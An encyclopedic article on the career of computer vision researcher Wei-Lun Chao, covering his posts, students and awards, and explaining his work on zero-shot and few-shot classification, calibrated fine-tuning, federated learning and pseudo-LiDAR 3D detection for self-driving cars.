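# Wei-Lun Chao: Career and Research in Computer Vision

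## Education, posts and honours

Wei-Lun (Harry) Chao (趙偉崙) is a researcher in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples, and in computer vision, which applies such programs to images and other sensor data. He joined Boston University in January 2026 and is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering there. He has published more than 70 papers in first-tier conferences, according to *Wei-Lun (Harry) Chao, PhD*, his profile at the university's Hariri Institute. Nearly all of his work is joint. Much of it concerns image classifiers that have few or no examples of some classes to learn from. He has also worked on detecting cars and pedestrians in three dimensions for self-driving vehicles, and on models that recognise species and their traits in photographs.

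Sources differ on Chao's rank at Boston University. Barlow (2025), in *Boston University Names Seven Junior Faculty Career Development Professors*, announced him as an incoming assistant professor, and Kleber, in *New ECE Professor Harry Chao's Approach to Machine Learning Meets Reality*, gave him the same title. The Hariri profile, which the university last changed in July 2026, lists him as an associate professor in its text but still as an assistant professor in its heading. *Wei-Lun Chao*, his entry in the university's College of Engineering directory, also lists him as an associate professor. He already held that rank at Ohio State University, which is still listed as his employer on his personal website, where the latest news item dates from June 2025.

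### Education and posts

Chao studied communication engineering in Taiwan, with a bachelor's degree from National Chiao Tung University and a master's from National Taiwan University. He then did a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) under Fei Sha. *趙偉崙 Wei-Lun (Harry) Chao's Website* has a dated log of his papers, talks and grants that goes back to April 2016 and covers his later years at USC. In 2016 he had two papers accepted at CVPR, the main annual conference in computer vision, and two at its European counterpart, ECCV. His research in those years included zero-shot learning (recognising a class from a description, with no labelled images of it), automatic video summarisation, and visual question answering, in which a program answers a written question about a picture. He spent the summer of 2017 as an intern at Microsoft Research in Redmond.

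In the spring of 2018 he gave a talk on transfer learning at seven companies and universities, including Cornell and Ohio State, his next two employers. In June he defended his thesis, "Transfer Learning for Intelligent Systems in the Wild", a title that would also fit most of his later work. Transfer learning means reusing what a model has learned from one task or body of data on another, usually one with fewer examples. "In the wild" is the field's common phrase for uncontrolled, real-world conditions.

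The only guide to Chao's co-authors outside Sha's group is a rough one, Rankless' *Wei‐Lun Chao*, a page of aggregated publication data. It lists Boqing Gong and Kristen Grauman alongside Sha, without dates. Gong was still writing with Chao in 2021, when they co-authored two papers about detecting objects that are rare in the training data.

Chao began a one-year postdoctoral post at Cornell in August 2018, working with Kilian Weinberger, a machine learning researcher, and Mark Campbell, who works on robotics. Self-driving cars first appear in Chao's log during this year. He had a preprint on the subject out by December 2018, and in April 2019 the *Cornell Chronicle* and the National Science Foundation (NSF) reported on a paper about pseudo-LiDAR, a way of using cameras to get the sort of 3D data that normally requires a laser scanner. The collaboration continued after he left the post, and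 Tai-Yu Pan, one of Chao's later students, lists driving papers from 2024 on his CV with Weinberger, Campbell and their colleague Bharath Hariharan as co-authors.

Ohio State hired Chao as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering in August 2019 and promoted him to associate professor, with tenure, in May 2025. In September 2021 he joined two NSF institutes: Imageomics, which studies biological traits through images, and ICICLE, which develops shared computing infrastructure for AI. He worked with his colleague Yu Su on programs that follow written directions through a building.

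In separate medical research, Chao worked with the physician Somashekar Krishna and a large clinical team to train neural networks that assess how dangerous a growth in the pancreatic ducts is, using microscope images taken inside the body. Two papers from this work are on Pan's CV. In April 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a project that Krishna leads.

He left Ohio State after six and a half years. He is a member of Boston University's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and, according to the university's *New Faculty*, of a research group called MINDS.

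### Students, funders and the AutoDrive team

Four students had finished doctorates under Chao by June 2025. His log stops there, so the count may since have grown.

Cheng Zhang was the first of Chao's PhD students to graduate, in July 2022, with Dong Xuan as a second adviser. Zhang's dissertation was titled "Learning with Imperfect Data and Supervision for Visual Perception and Understanding" (*Cheng Zhang, Texas A&M University*), which nearly describes Chao's own research programme. Zhang spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University and is now an assistant professor at Texas A&M.

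Hong-You Chen followed in November 2023. In his biography on Underline, a site for conference talks (*Hong-You Chen*), he described his research as making models work despite biased data, privacy concerns and scarce labels. Jihyung Kil, who worked on combining vision with language, defended in July 2024. He is now a research scientist at Adobe, according to Adobe Research's page *Jihyung Kil*. Pan, who had trained as a chemical engineer, finished in November 2024 with work on detecting objects in images and 3D scans.

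Chao's former staff profile at Ohio State University lists the NSF, the NIH, the Office of Naval Research, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and Google as funders. By Chao's own account, he was the only principal investigator on the Cisco grant of April 2022 and led one site's share of an NSF project funded in July 2021. The Navy funding came through a federal program for joint projects between small firms and research institutions, with a first phase in June 2022 and a second in August 2023.

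Chao also advised Ohio State's AI club and Buckeye AutoDrive, a student team in the SAE AutoDrive Challenge II. General Motors and SAE International, an engineering standards body, sponsor the contest. Ten universities each get a Chevrolet Bolt and must automate it to drive an urban course at SAE's Level 4, which means the car does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human ready to take over.

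Accounts of Chao's role differ slightly. W. Clem Karl, who chairs his new department, told Barlow that Chao had co-led the team. When Ohio State University announced the team, the mechanical engineer Qadeer Ahmed headed the faculty advisers and Chao was one of four others. Pan led the students, who did the building. *Perception System in SAE AutoDrive Competition II (Won Second Place)*, a project page on Pan's website, records second place in the first year's event, when the teams were still running their systems from a portable cart. The contest has run past its planned four years, and Buckeye AutoDrive, with more than 50 student members, had a fifth-year event on its calendar for 31 May 2026.

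### Honours

- 2019: outstanding reviewer at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.
- March 2023: Lumley Research Award, from Ohio State's College of Engineering. In Ohio State University's *Two MAE faculty win the 2023 Lumley Research Award*, the two other winners receive it for their research over five years.
- August 2023: the title of Distinguished Assistant Professor of Engineering Inclusive Excellence, from the same college.
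- April 2024: his department's Faculty Teaching Award.
- June 2024: Best Student Paper Award at CVPR, jointly with his co-authors on BioCLIP, a model for identifying species.
- March 2025: Lumley Interdisciplinary Research Award, with the Imageomics team.
- March 2025: Ohio State's Early Career Distinguished Scholar Award.
- 2025: Peter J. Levine Career Development Professorship at Boston University, running to 2028.
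- 2026: Junior Faculty Fellow at the Hariri Institute.

The Early Career Distinguished Scholar Award is among the highest that Ohio State gives its staff each year. Departments nominate candidates, a committee of senior faculty chooses the winners, and the winners receive an honorarium and a research grant to spend over three years. There were three winners in 2025. Ohio State University's *2025 Distinguished Scholars and Early Career Distinguished Scholars* gives the criterion as promise of significant contributions to the university and the field "for years to come", so the award is based partly on expected future work. So is the Levine professorship, for which deans and colleagues nominate junior faculty. Its winners receive three years of support for salary or research.

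Ohio State University's *Harry Chao receives 2025 Early Career Distinguished Scholar Award* quotes three of the nomination letters. Weinberger singled out a recent project that uses only one car's sensor readings and the positions of vehicles detected by a second car to compute what the two cars would have sensed together. He called it "a really clever idea" because it also works as a simulator. Given a real scan and a few imaginary cars, the program produces the scan that would have resulted if those cars had been there. Charles Stewart of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wrote that Chao "shares credit widely, and absorbs blame when ideas don't pan out". Jia-Bin Huang of the University of Maryland praised his peer reviewing, which many productive researchers avoid.

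The warmth of these letters is unsurprising, since people write them to help a candidate win and both Weinberger and Stewart have published with Chao. Huang's point has some outside support, since NeurIPS recognized Chao's reviewing in 2019 and he regularly serves there as an area chair, overseeing the review of a batch of papers.

### Imperfect data

Chao calls his main subject machine learning with imperfect data. His Ohio State University profile defines this as data that are limited, noisy, inaccessible or "distribution-shifting", and Boston University has since added "heterogeneous" to the list. The label fits almost any dataset from outside a laboratory, and it describes how he picks problems more than any single method. To understand the effect of each kind of imperfection, one needs to know how a classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, reaches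 its answer.

The program is usually a neural network, and it works in two steps. It first turns the pixels into features, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for; the network arrives at them during training. It then computes a score for every class, which the technical literature also calls a logit. In the commonest design each class *c* has a list of weights *w_c*, as long as the list of features *f*, and a constant *b_c*, and its score is

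*s_c = w_c · f + b_c*

The classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature by the matching weight, adding up the products, and then adding the constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 4.1 for deer, 3.8 for elk and −2 for bicycle, the prediction is deer, by a margin of 0.3. Anything that raises all the deer scores by half a point will therefore cause many elk photographs to be classified as deer, even if the features are excellent.

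Training determines the weights, the constants and the network that makes the features. The program works through images labelled with the correct class, and after each small batch it adjusts its numbers so that the right class scores a little higher against the others. Researchers hold back a second set of labelled images, the test data, and report accuracy as the share of these that the program classifies correctly. They use separate images because a program that had merely memorised its training images would do perfectly on those and badly on the test.

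A good test result predicts later performance only if the later images resemble the test images. In training, a model learns whatever separates the classes in its data, relevant or not. If a photographer happened to take every deer picture in daylight and every elk picture at dusk, brightness alone would separate the two, and the model would learn to depend on it. It would still do well on test images from the same collection, but it would start making mistakes when shown deer at dusk. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift, and it lowers accuracy because the model relies on patterns that no longer hold.

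The proportions of the classes can also change between training and testing. With 990 deer and 10 elk in the training data, a program that always answers "deer" is right 99% of the time, which leaves little error for training to reduce. On a test with equal numbers of each animal, the same program is right only half the time and gets every elk wrong. If the training data contain no elk at all, an ordinary classifier cannot identify one, because it doesn't compute a score for elk.

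Noise is an error in the data, such as a wrong label or a bad sensor reading, and a network can learn these errors too. Collecting more and better data often solves these problems, but large, carefully labelled datasets are slow and expensive to make, as Kleber points out in explaining Chao's approach. Other data can't be freely collected. Hospitals, for instance, may be unable to share their scans. One response is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own machines and shares only the changes to the model.

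## Classifiers trained on missing, scarce or scattered data

### Zero-shot learning

Zero-shot learning lets a classifier score a class missing from its training data by using a description of that class. Suppose a program has labelled photographs of horses and tigers but none of zebras, and also has a list of attributes, such as stripes and hooves, for all three animals. It can learn what each attribute looks like from the horses and tigers, then use the zebra's list to build a rough zebra classifier. Horses and tigers are called seen classes, and zebras are an unseen class.

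At USC, Chao worked on this problem with Soravit Changpinyo, Gong and Sha. Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning*, introduced a method called SynC, which produces the list of weights *w_c* for an unseen class by mixing. It first learns a stock of base classifiers from the images of the seen classes. Each base classifier also has a position among the attributes, as if it belonged to an animal of its own, though these "phantom" classes match nothing real. The weights of a real class are an average of the base classifiers, in which those closest to the class's own attributes count for most:

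*w_c = s_c1 v_1 + s_c2 v_2 + … + s_cR v_R*

Here *v_r* is a base classifier and *s_cr* is its share. The shares for any class add up to 1. The zebra's shares depend only on its attributes, so the program can compute them, and hence the zebra's weights, without a zebra image. For ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled images, the team used word vectors instead of attributes. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from how a class's name occurs in Wikipedia. This let the team build classifiers for more than 20,000 unseen classes from 1,000 seen ones. A later journal version, *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues, 2018), added a second method, which predicts a typical example of the unseen class.

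### When seen classes are also possible answers

Nearly everyone in the field tested such methods only on images of unseen classes and had the program choose among those classes alone. In practice, images may also show seen classes, which tend to be the more common ones. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) studied generalized zero-shot learning, in which a program may answer with any class, seen or unseen. They held back a fifth of the images of seen classes and mixed them with the images of unseen classes for testing.

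Accuracy on unseen classes fell sharply when the seen classes were also allowed as answers. One dataset, Animals with Attributes, has 40 seen and 10 unseen animals. One version of SynC identified the unseen animals correctly 70.1% of the time when choosing among only those ten, but 0.3% of the time when choosing among all fifty, where random guessing would score 2%. Its accuracy on the seen animals stayed at 67.3%. Of the five methods that Chao and colleagues tried, the one that held up best on this dataset still fell from 63.7% to 9.5%. On a set of 200 bird species, the same version of SynC fell from 53.0% to 8.4%.

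The cause lay in how the seen classes had trained. The horse classifier had learned to give low scores to tigers, because it had tiger images to practise on, but it had never had a zebra as a counterexample. Scores for seen classes therefore came out too high on images of unseen ones. The correction that the four researchers proposed, which they called calibrated stacking, is to subtract a constant γ (gamma), the calibration factor, from the score of every seen class. If *f_c(x)* is the score of class *c* for image *x*, the prediction is the class with the highest value of

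*f_c(x) − γ · [c is seen]*

where the bracket equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. Take a photograph of a zebra for which the best seen class, horse, scores 6.1 and the best unseen class, zebra, scores 5.4. Without the correction the answer is horse. With γ = 1 the horse's score drops to 5.1 and the answer is zebra. The ranking among seen classes doesn't change, and neither does the ranking among unseen ones, so γ affects only the choice between the two groups.

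Subtracting γ from the seen classes' scores also creates new mistakes. A photograph of a horse that scores 6.0 for horse and 5.2 for zebra is now labeled zebra. A very large γ rules out the seen classes, as the old test did, and a very negative one rules out the unseen classes. To compare methods without settling on one value, the team varied γ across its whole range and plotted accuracy on seen classes against accuracy on unseen classes. The area under this seen-unseen accuracy curve is at most 1, and it is high only if a method can do well on both groups at once.

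On this measure they compared calibration with novelty detection, an existing approach. A novelty detector first checks whether an image resembles the training data, then passes it to the classifiers for either seen or unseen classes. One detector they tried fits a statistical model to the seen images and flags images that are unlikely under it, and the other uses the distance to the nearest seen classes. Calibration scored higher with all five zero-shot methods on both datasets. With the best version of SynC, its area on the animal dataset was 0.583, compared with 0.424 and 0.373 for the two detectors. Chao and colleagues wrote that this is probably because the detectors treat all seen classes as one group and lose the differences between them. When the program gives only one answer, calibration also works as a kind of novelty detector. It treats an image as new if the best unseen score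 comes within γ of the best seen score, so it uses everything the classifiers have learned about individual classes.

Calibration can't make up for a poor description of a class, however. The team took 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ImageNet classes and replaced the word vector of each class's name with the average features of some of its images. The area under the curve was 0.04 with word vectors, 0.08 with the features of one image per class, and 0.20 with the average features of ten. An ordinary classifier trained on about 1,000 labelled images of every class reached 0.35.

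### A few images per class

Few-shot learning is the problem of recognising a class from a handful of labelled images. Chao's paper on it, *SimpleShot* (2019), written with Yan Wang, Weinberger and Laurens van der Maaten, uses a very simple method. *Few-Shot Histopathology Image Classification* (2024) describes it as training a network in the ordinary way on classes with many images, then using the network only to turn images into features. For each new class, the program averages the features of the few labelled examples, and it assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Many rival methods train on "episodes", thousands of small artificial few-shot tasks that imitate the final one. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Few-Shot Classification Models* (2024) says SimpleShot differs from them mainly in not using episodes.

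### What fine-tuning damages

People often fine-tune a trained classifier on their own images, which may cover only some of the classes it already knows. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024), by Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues including Chao, examines what this does to the other classes. In one experiment, the team took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on paintings, cartoons or sketches of half its classes, then tested it on such pictures of all the classes. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes used in fine-tuning and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the others. A 2023 paper led by Cheng-Hao Tu, also with Chao, had treated this loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

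The damage could be in the features, or in the scores that the last layer computes from them. To test the features alone, Mai and colleagues ignored the last layer and assigned each image to the nearest class average, as SimpleShot does, using averages from held-out images of every class. Accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after it. They then used the last layer's scores again, but allowed only absent classes as answers. On the sketches, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.2%. So the network had become better at telling the absent classes apart, although it had been trained on no sketches of them. It misclassified them because the scores of the classes used in fine-tuning had risen above theirs. This was the same failure as in 2016, and the team applied the same remedy, this time by adding γ to the scores of the absent classes.

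Why would practice on some classes improve the features of others? The team worked this out for a small linear network. One training step on *N* images changes the features *z* of any other image *x* as follows:

*z ← z − (η/N) Σ_i g_i (x_i · x)*

Here *x_i* is a training image, *g_i* is the direction in which a change to its features would increase the error, and *η* sets the size of the step. The product *x_i · x* is large when the two images are alike. A sketch of a wolf therefore receives much the same adjustment as the sketches of dogs that the network trained on. If drawing changes the look of dogs and wolves in similar ways, the adjustment helps both. The paper presents this as a preliminary explanation. It fits another of the paper's results, that the benefit shrinks when the practised classes are all dogs and the absent ones include televisions and trucks.

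Choosing γ is harder than applying it, because the user has no images of the absent classes in the new style. The paper gives two methods. The first takes each training image, averages the scores of the fine-tuning classes that are wrong for it, and subtracts the average score of the absent classes. The two averages are about equal before fine-tuning, so the difference afterwards estimates the bias. The second method splits the fine-tuning classes into two parts, fine-tunes the original model on one part, finds the γ that balances accuracy between the parts, and uses that value on the model fine-tuned on all of them.

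| Accuracy on all classes, % (absent classes only) | ImageNet paintings and sketches | Office-Home | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.6 (23.8) | 63.8 (65.5) | 58.3 (57.4) |
| After fine-tuning | 43.3 (3.5) | 53.5 (22.4) | 62.8 (39.1) |
| With γ from the score gap | 55.9 (30.5) | 65.0 (44.9) | 66.8 (48.2) |
| With γ from the rehearsal | 57.1 (54.0) | 72.2 (63.1) | 57.4 (67.8) |
| With the best γ, chosen on the test data | 60.8 (47.6) | 72.7 (66.9) | 69.3 (62.8) |
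| Fine-tuned on images of all classes | 71.1 (69.8) | 82.1 (82.9) | 80.6 (81.3) |

Office-Home has everyday objects in four visual styles, and VTAB is a group of varied datasets, eight of which the team used. Neither way of setting γ is reliably better. The rehearsal does well on the first two benchmarks, but on VTAB it overcorrects and leaves the model worse than with no correction. The 2023 method, which changes the training, scored 47.5%, 72.0% and 63.8% overall, so adding a single constant roughly matches it on Office-Home and can clearly beat it on the paintings and sketches.

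The finding also depends on the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights based on errors. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it held at all the learning rates and other settings the team tried. With adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, it did not hold when the settings were badly chosen, and these optimizers needed a small learning rate to do as well as plain stochastic gradient descent.

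The worrying result is on iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and the benchmark closest to how someone would really use such a model. The team fine-tuned on a camera's early pictures, such as those from its first month, and tested on later ones. Accuracy among the absent species alone fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, and the area under the accuracy curve fell from 0.156 to 0.130. No choice of γ can correct this. The authors attribute the decline to seasons and migration, which make even the species included in fine-tuning differ between training and test.

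### Federated learning

In federated learning the data holders, or clients, often have different classes from one another. The standard method, federated averaging, goes through the same round many times:

1. A central server sends its current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains its copy for a while on its own images.
3. The clients send their copies back.
4. The server averages the copies, weight by weight, and counts clients with more images more heavily.

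This works well if every client has a similar mix of images. But if one client has mostly deer and another mostly elk, the first client's copy learns to score deer high and elk low, the second learns the reverse, and each adjusts its features to its own task. The longer they train, the more the copies diverge, and their average may not be good at either task. In *On Bridging Generic and Personalized Federated Learning for Image Classification* (2021), Chen and Chao spread CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, unevenly over 20 clients. The averaged model reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for a model trained on all the data in one place. With a more uneven split, it reached 57.6%.

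Some researchers want one generic model that works for everybody, while others want a personalized model for each client, which need only suit that client's own mix of classes. The two groups had mostly developed separate methods. Chen and Chao noticed that the methods for training a generic model also produce personalized models, in step 2, and then discard them. When they kept these local models, accuracy on each client's own mix was 85.1%, compared with 69.4% for the averaged model, and matched or beat nearly all the methods designed for personalization. They attribute this to the averaging, which restarts every client from the shared model each round and so keeps a client with few images from merely memorising them.

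Their own method, FED-ROD, gives the network two final layers on top of a shared feature extractor. The generic layer produces one set of scores, and the personalized layer produces a second set that the client adds to the first to make predictions for its own data. The server averages the clients' copies of the feature extractor and generic layer, while each personalized layer stays on its client.

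The two layers train with different losses, a loss being the measure of error that training reduces. The personalized layer uses the ordinary one, cross-entropy. If *g_c* is the score for class *c* and *y* is the correct class, it is

*−log( exp(g_y) / Σ_c exp(g_c) )*

A client with 990 deer and 10 elk can lower this by favouring deer, which is right for that client and bad for everyone else. The features and the generic layer therefore use a balanced loss, in which *N_c* is the number of images the client has of class *c*:

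*−log( N_y exp(g_y) / Σ_c N_c exp(g_c) )*

Multiplying by *N_c* has the same effect as adding log *N_c* to the score. During training, this adds 4.6 points more to the score for deer than to the score for elk (log 990 − log 10), so the network has to score its few elk images more than 4.6 points higher for elk than for deer to classify them correctly. At test time nothing is added, and most of the bias towards deer disappears. A class that the client lacks has *N_c* = 0 and drops out of the sum, so training no longer pushes its score down. The loss does during training roughly what γ does afterwards. It also trains all clients to classify every class well, so their copies drift apart less.

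| CIFAR-10, 20 clients, accuracy in % | Generic | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 68.6 | 85.1 |
| With the balanced loss, one last layer | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| The same, then fine-tuned by each client | 76.8 | 84.5 |
| FED-ROD | 76.9 | 86.8 |

The balanced loss accounts for the whole gain in generic accuracy, but with a single last layer it lowers personalized accuracy by nine points. Adding the second layer restores those points and raises personalized accuracy slightly further. The advantage over FedDyn, the strongest rival, is larger in generic accuracy (76.9% against 72.5%) than in personalized accuracy (86.8% against 85.4%).

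FED-ROD can also serve clients that took no part in the training. In one version, a small extra network produces a personalized layer from a client's class proportions. On CIFAR-10, this gave new clients 75.7% accuracy before any training of their own, compared with 56.2% from federated averaging. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the difference was under two percentage points.

All of this helps only with uneven classes. When the clients were 2,185 people, each with their own handwritten digits, accuracy rose only from 97.0% to 97.3%, though there was little room for improvement. Chen and Chao acknowledge that differences in how a class looks from client to client are hard to correct without access to the data. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) points out that FED-ROD also adds its two sets of scores in a fixed way. If a hospital's mix of patients changes, its personalized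 layer still favours the old mix.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

Most federated learning research used to start from a network with random weights. *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2023), another paper Chao co-wrote, started from weights already trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of federated averaging from 82.7% to 90.8% and narrowed its gap with training on all the data in one place from 9.0 points to 2.5. On photographs of plants and animals divided by location among 136 clients, accuracy rose from 12.2% to 45.6%. With pre-training, more elaborate federated methods lost most of their advantage over plain averaging.

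The local copies still drifted apart, but they had become easier to average, because different mixtures of them all gave similar error. The choice of pre-trained weights also matters. On chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, ImageNet weights gave 69.1% and random weights 68.9%, while weights trained on computer-generated fractals gave 74.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Where to Begin?*, found independently that pre-training reduces the harm from uneven data. In 2025, *Initialization Matters* described pre-training as increasingly standard across machine learning and examined theoretically why it helps plain federated averaging so much.

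Zero-shot learning has changed as well. CLIP, a large model trained on images paired with text, can score a class from its name alone, and BioCLIP does the same for species. The training data for such models probably includes many of the "unseen" classes, so the challenge is now often to preserve what the model has already learned. The VTAB figures above come from CLIP, whose accuracy on absent classes fell from 57.4% to 39.1% when Mai and colleagues fine-tuned it on the others. Federated learning has the same problem. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, from October 2026, warns that a personalized model can do well on its own client's images and still fail to recognise classes that other clients hold.

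## Detecting objects in 3D for self-driving cars

A self-driving car must estimate the distance to other vehicles and pedestrians, as well as locate them in an image. A 3D detector draws a box around each object, with a position, a length, width and height, and a heading. Researchers compare this box with one drawn by a human annotator. They measure the overlap by dividing the volume the two boxes share by the volume they cover together. The main benchmark for this work was KITTI, a collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe, Germany, dating from 2011. It has a strict threshold for cars, counting one as found only if the overlap is at least 0.7. If a box for a four-metre car has exactly the right size and heading but sits 0.75 m too far down the road, the overlap is (4 − 0.75) / (4 + 0.75), or 0.68, and the detector gets no credit.

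Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP). A detector gives each box a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower scores finds more cars but also adds false alarms. AP averages the share of correct boxes over this range, so a detector that finds every car without a false alarm scores 100%. KITTI's organisers limit access to the official test, so researchers report most results on 3,769 labelled validation images that they keep out of training.

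Before 2019, the successful detectors relied on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. LiDAR was accurate but expensive. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) put the price of a model with 64 laser beams at about $75,000. Cameras cost far less, but detectors that used only images were much less accurate. *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2018) cited an average precision of 66% for a leading LiDAR method at detecting cars on the KITTI benchmark, and 10% for the best image-only method.

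Wang, Chao and their co-authors thought image-based detectors performed poorly because of the format in which they received distances, while most people blamed the poor precision of distances estimated from images. Earlier systems added depth to the picture as an extra channel alongside the colours and ran an ordinary image network over it. Such a network combines neighbouring pixels, but at the edge of a car, one pixel may belong to the car and the next to a building far behind it. Distant cars also look small, so a patch of pixels that covers a whole distant car might cover only the wing mirror of a nearby one. To show the effect of combining neighbouring pixels, the team blurred a depth map slightly and converted it to 3D points. The cars in the result were much longer than real ones.

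### Pseudo-LiDAR

The alternative, which the team developed during Chao's postdoctoral year at Cornell and presented at CVPR in 2019, was to turn the depth map into a point cloud before detecting anything:

1. Two cameras, mounted side by side, take a picture at the same moment. For each pixel in the left image, a neural network estimates how far to the side the same point appears in the right image. This shift, in pixels, is the disparity *d*.
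2. The program converts disparity into depth, *Z = f · b / d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *b* is the distance between the cameras.
3. It then works out where each pixel lies in space. For a pixel at (*u*, *v*) in an image with its centre at (*c_u*, *c_v*), the sideways position is *x = (u − c_u) · Z / f* and the vertical position is *y = (v − c_v) · Z / f*.
4. After removing points too high to belong to a car or a person, it passes the rest to a detector designed for LiDAR, which the team had retrained on points of this kind.

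The headline result was that accuracy for cars within about 30 m rose from 22%, with a single-camera method, to 74%. Both figures are for the view from above, which ignores height. In full 3D, the same two systems scored 10.5% and 61.9%. A fairer comparison is between two-camera systems on the cars that KITTI classes as moderately difficult, where the previous best was 9.8% and pseudo-LiDAR scored 45.3%. With real LiDAR, the same detector scored 73.5%.

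Wang, Chao and colleagues also tested the effect of the format alone by giving one detector the same camera depths in two forms. It scored 6.6% with the depths as extra image channels and 45.3% with them as a point cloud.

### Why distant cars are hard

Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so errors grow quickly with distance. Take cameras 0.54 m apart with a focal length of 720 pixels, close to KITTI's own set-up. The product *f · b* is 388.8, so a disparity of 10 pixels means a depth of 38.9 m and a disparity of 9 pixels means 43.2 m. An error of one pixel has moved the car by 4.3 m, about its own length. At a disparity of 40 pixels the car is 9.7 m away, and the same error shifts it by only 0.25 m. In general, for small errors,

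*depth error ≈ (Z² / (f · b)) · disparity error*

The depth error is about sixteen times as large at four times the distance. For a car 39 m away, an error of a fifth of a pixel is enough to put an otherwise perfect box below KITTI's threshold.

Earlier stereo networks were trained to minimise error in disparity. A one-pixel error counted the same at 5 m as at 50 m, so much of the training went into correcting shifts of a few centimetres in nearby objects. In Pseudo-LiDAR++, You and colleagues trained the network to minimise error in metres instead. They also changed its internal grid. A stereo network scores a range of candidate disparities for each pixel, then smooths the scores between neighbouring candidates. Smoothing between 85 and 86 pixels moves a point by about 5 cm, but smoothing between 5 and 6 pixels can move it by more than 10 m. The new network spaces its candidates one metre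 apart in depth, so smoothing has the same effect at every distance.

The remaining errors followed a pattern. The network usually captured a car's shape but placed the whole car too near or too far, so You and colleagues added a cheap LiDAR with four beams to correct the position. Four beams are too few to show the shape of a car, but they give exact depths for a few points on it. The program first writes each camera point's depth as a weighted mix of the depths of its ten nearest neighbours. With *Z* as the list of depths and *W* as the table of weights, this means *Z ≈ WZ*. It then fixes the points that a beam has hit at their measured depths and chooses the rest of the corrected list, *Z′*, to minimise

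*‖Z′ − WZ′‖²*

This keeps each point in the same relation to its neighbours. If a beam shows that one point on a car is two metres too far away, the correction also moves the car's other points closer.

Both versions of pseudo-LiDAR train the depth network and the detector separately, although about 90% of the pixels that the depth network learns from show background. In *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, Qian, Garg and colleagues (2020) connected the two so that errors in the boxes also adjust the depth estimates. Some detectors divide space into cells that are either full or empty, so training cannot determine which way to move a misplaced point. For these detectors, the team replaced the full-or-empty entry with a value that changes smoothly as a point moves. On KITTI's official test, the score for moderately difficult cars rose slightly, from 42.4% to 43.9%.

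The validation results below all use the same detector, PointRCNN, so they show what each change contributed.

| Input to the detector | 3D AP, moderately difficult cars, % |
|---|---|
| Two cameras, original pseudo-LiDAR | 44.9 |
| With training on errors in metres | 46.8 |
| With the depth grid as well | 50.1 |
| With joint training as well | 51.7 |
| Four laser beams, no cameras | 53.1 |
| Cameras with the depth grid, corrected only where a beam hits | 56.1 |
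| Cameras with the depth grid, correction spread to neighbouring points | 63.8 |
| LiDAR with 64 beams | 78.9 |

The four-beam correction brought the largest gain, mostly from spreading the measurements to neighbouring points. It also helped with pedestrians, where another detector's accuracy rose from 27.4% with the original method to 44.4%. You and colleagues put the combined price of the cameras and the small LiDAR at under $1,000. However, they simulated the four beams by discarding most of the data from a 64-beam sensor, so a real cheap sensor might do worse. The system also trailed full LiDAR by more on the official test, scoring 54.7% against 75.8%.

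### The dispute over why it works

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation*, accepted that pseudo-LiDAR improved accuracy but disputed the explanation. They kept its 3D coordinates but stored them as an image, with *x*, *y* and *z* in each pixel instead of a colour. Accuracy hardly changed: with one camera it was 18.4% in either format, and with two it was 40.1% for the image and 39.8% for the point cloud. They concluded that the benefit comes from converting pixel positions into metres, which uses the camera's focal length and centre. When they gave their best detector pixel positions and depth instead of *x*, *y* and *z*, its accuracy dropped from 22.0% to 15.7%.

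The matching scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the picture version performed the same calculation as the point-cloud network. To copy the original method closely, it handled every pixel separately and then pooled the results. It never combined neighbouring pixels, the step that Wang, Chao and their co-authors had objected to. Ma and colleagues provided stronger evidence in a further experiment, in which an ordinary 18-layer image network that does combine neighbouring pixels scored 21.3% on the picture, against 20.5% for a point-cloud network with as many layers.

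A detector therefore doesn't need a point cloud. But coordinates in metres aren't enough on their own, because the image-style detector that scored 6.6% in the 2018 paper also had them. One likely reason Ma and colleagues did better is that they first cut out a patch around each car, which leaves less background to mix in.

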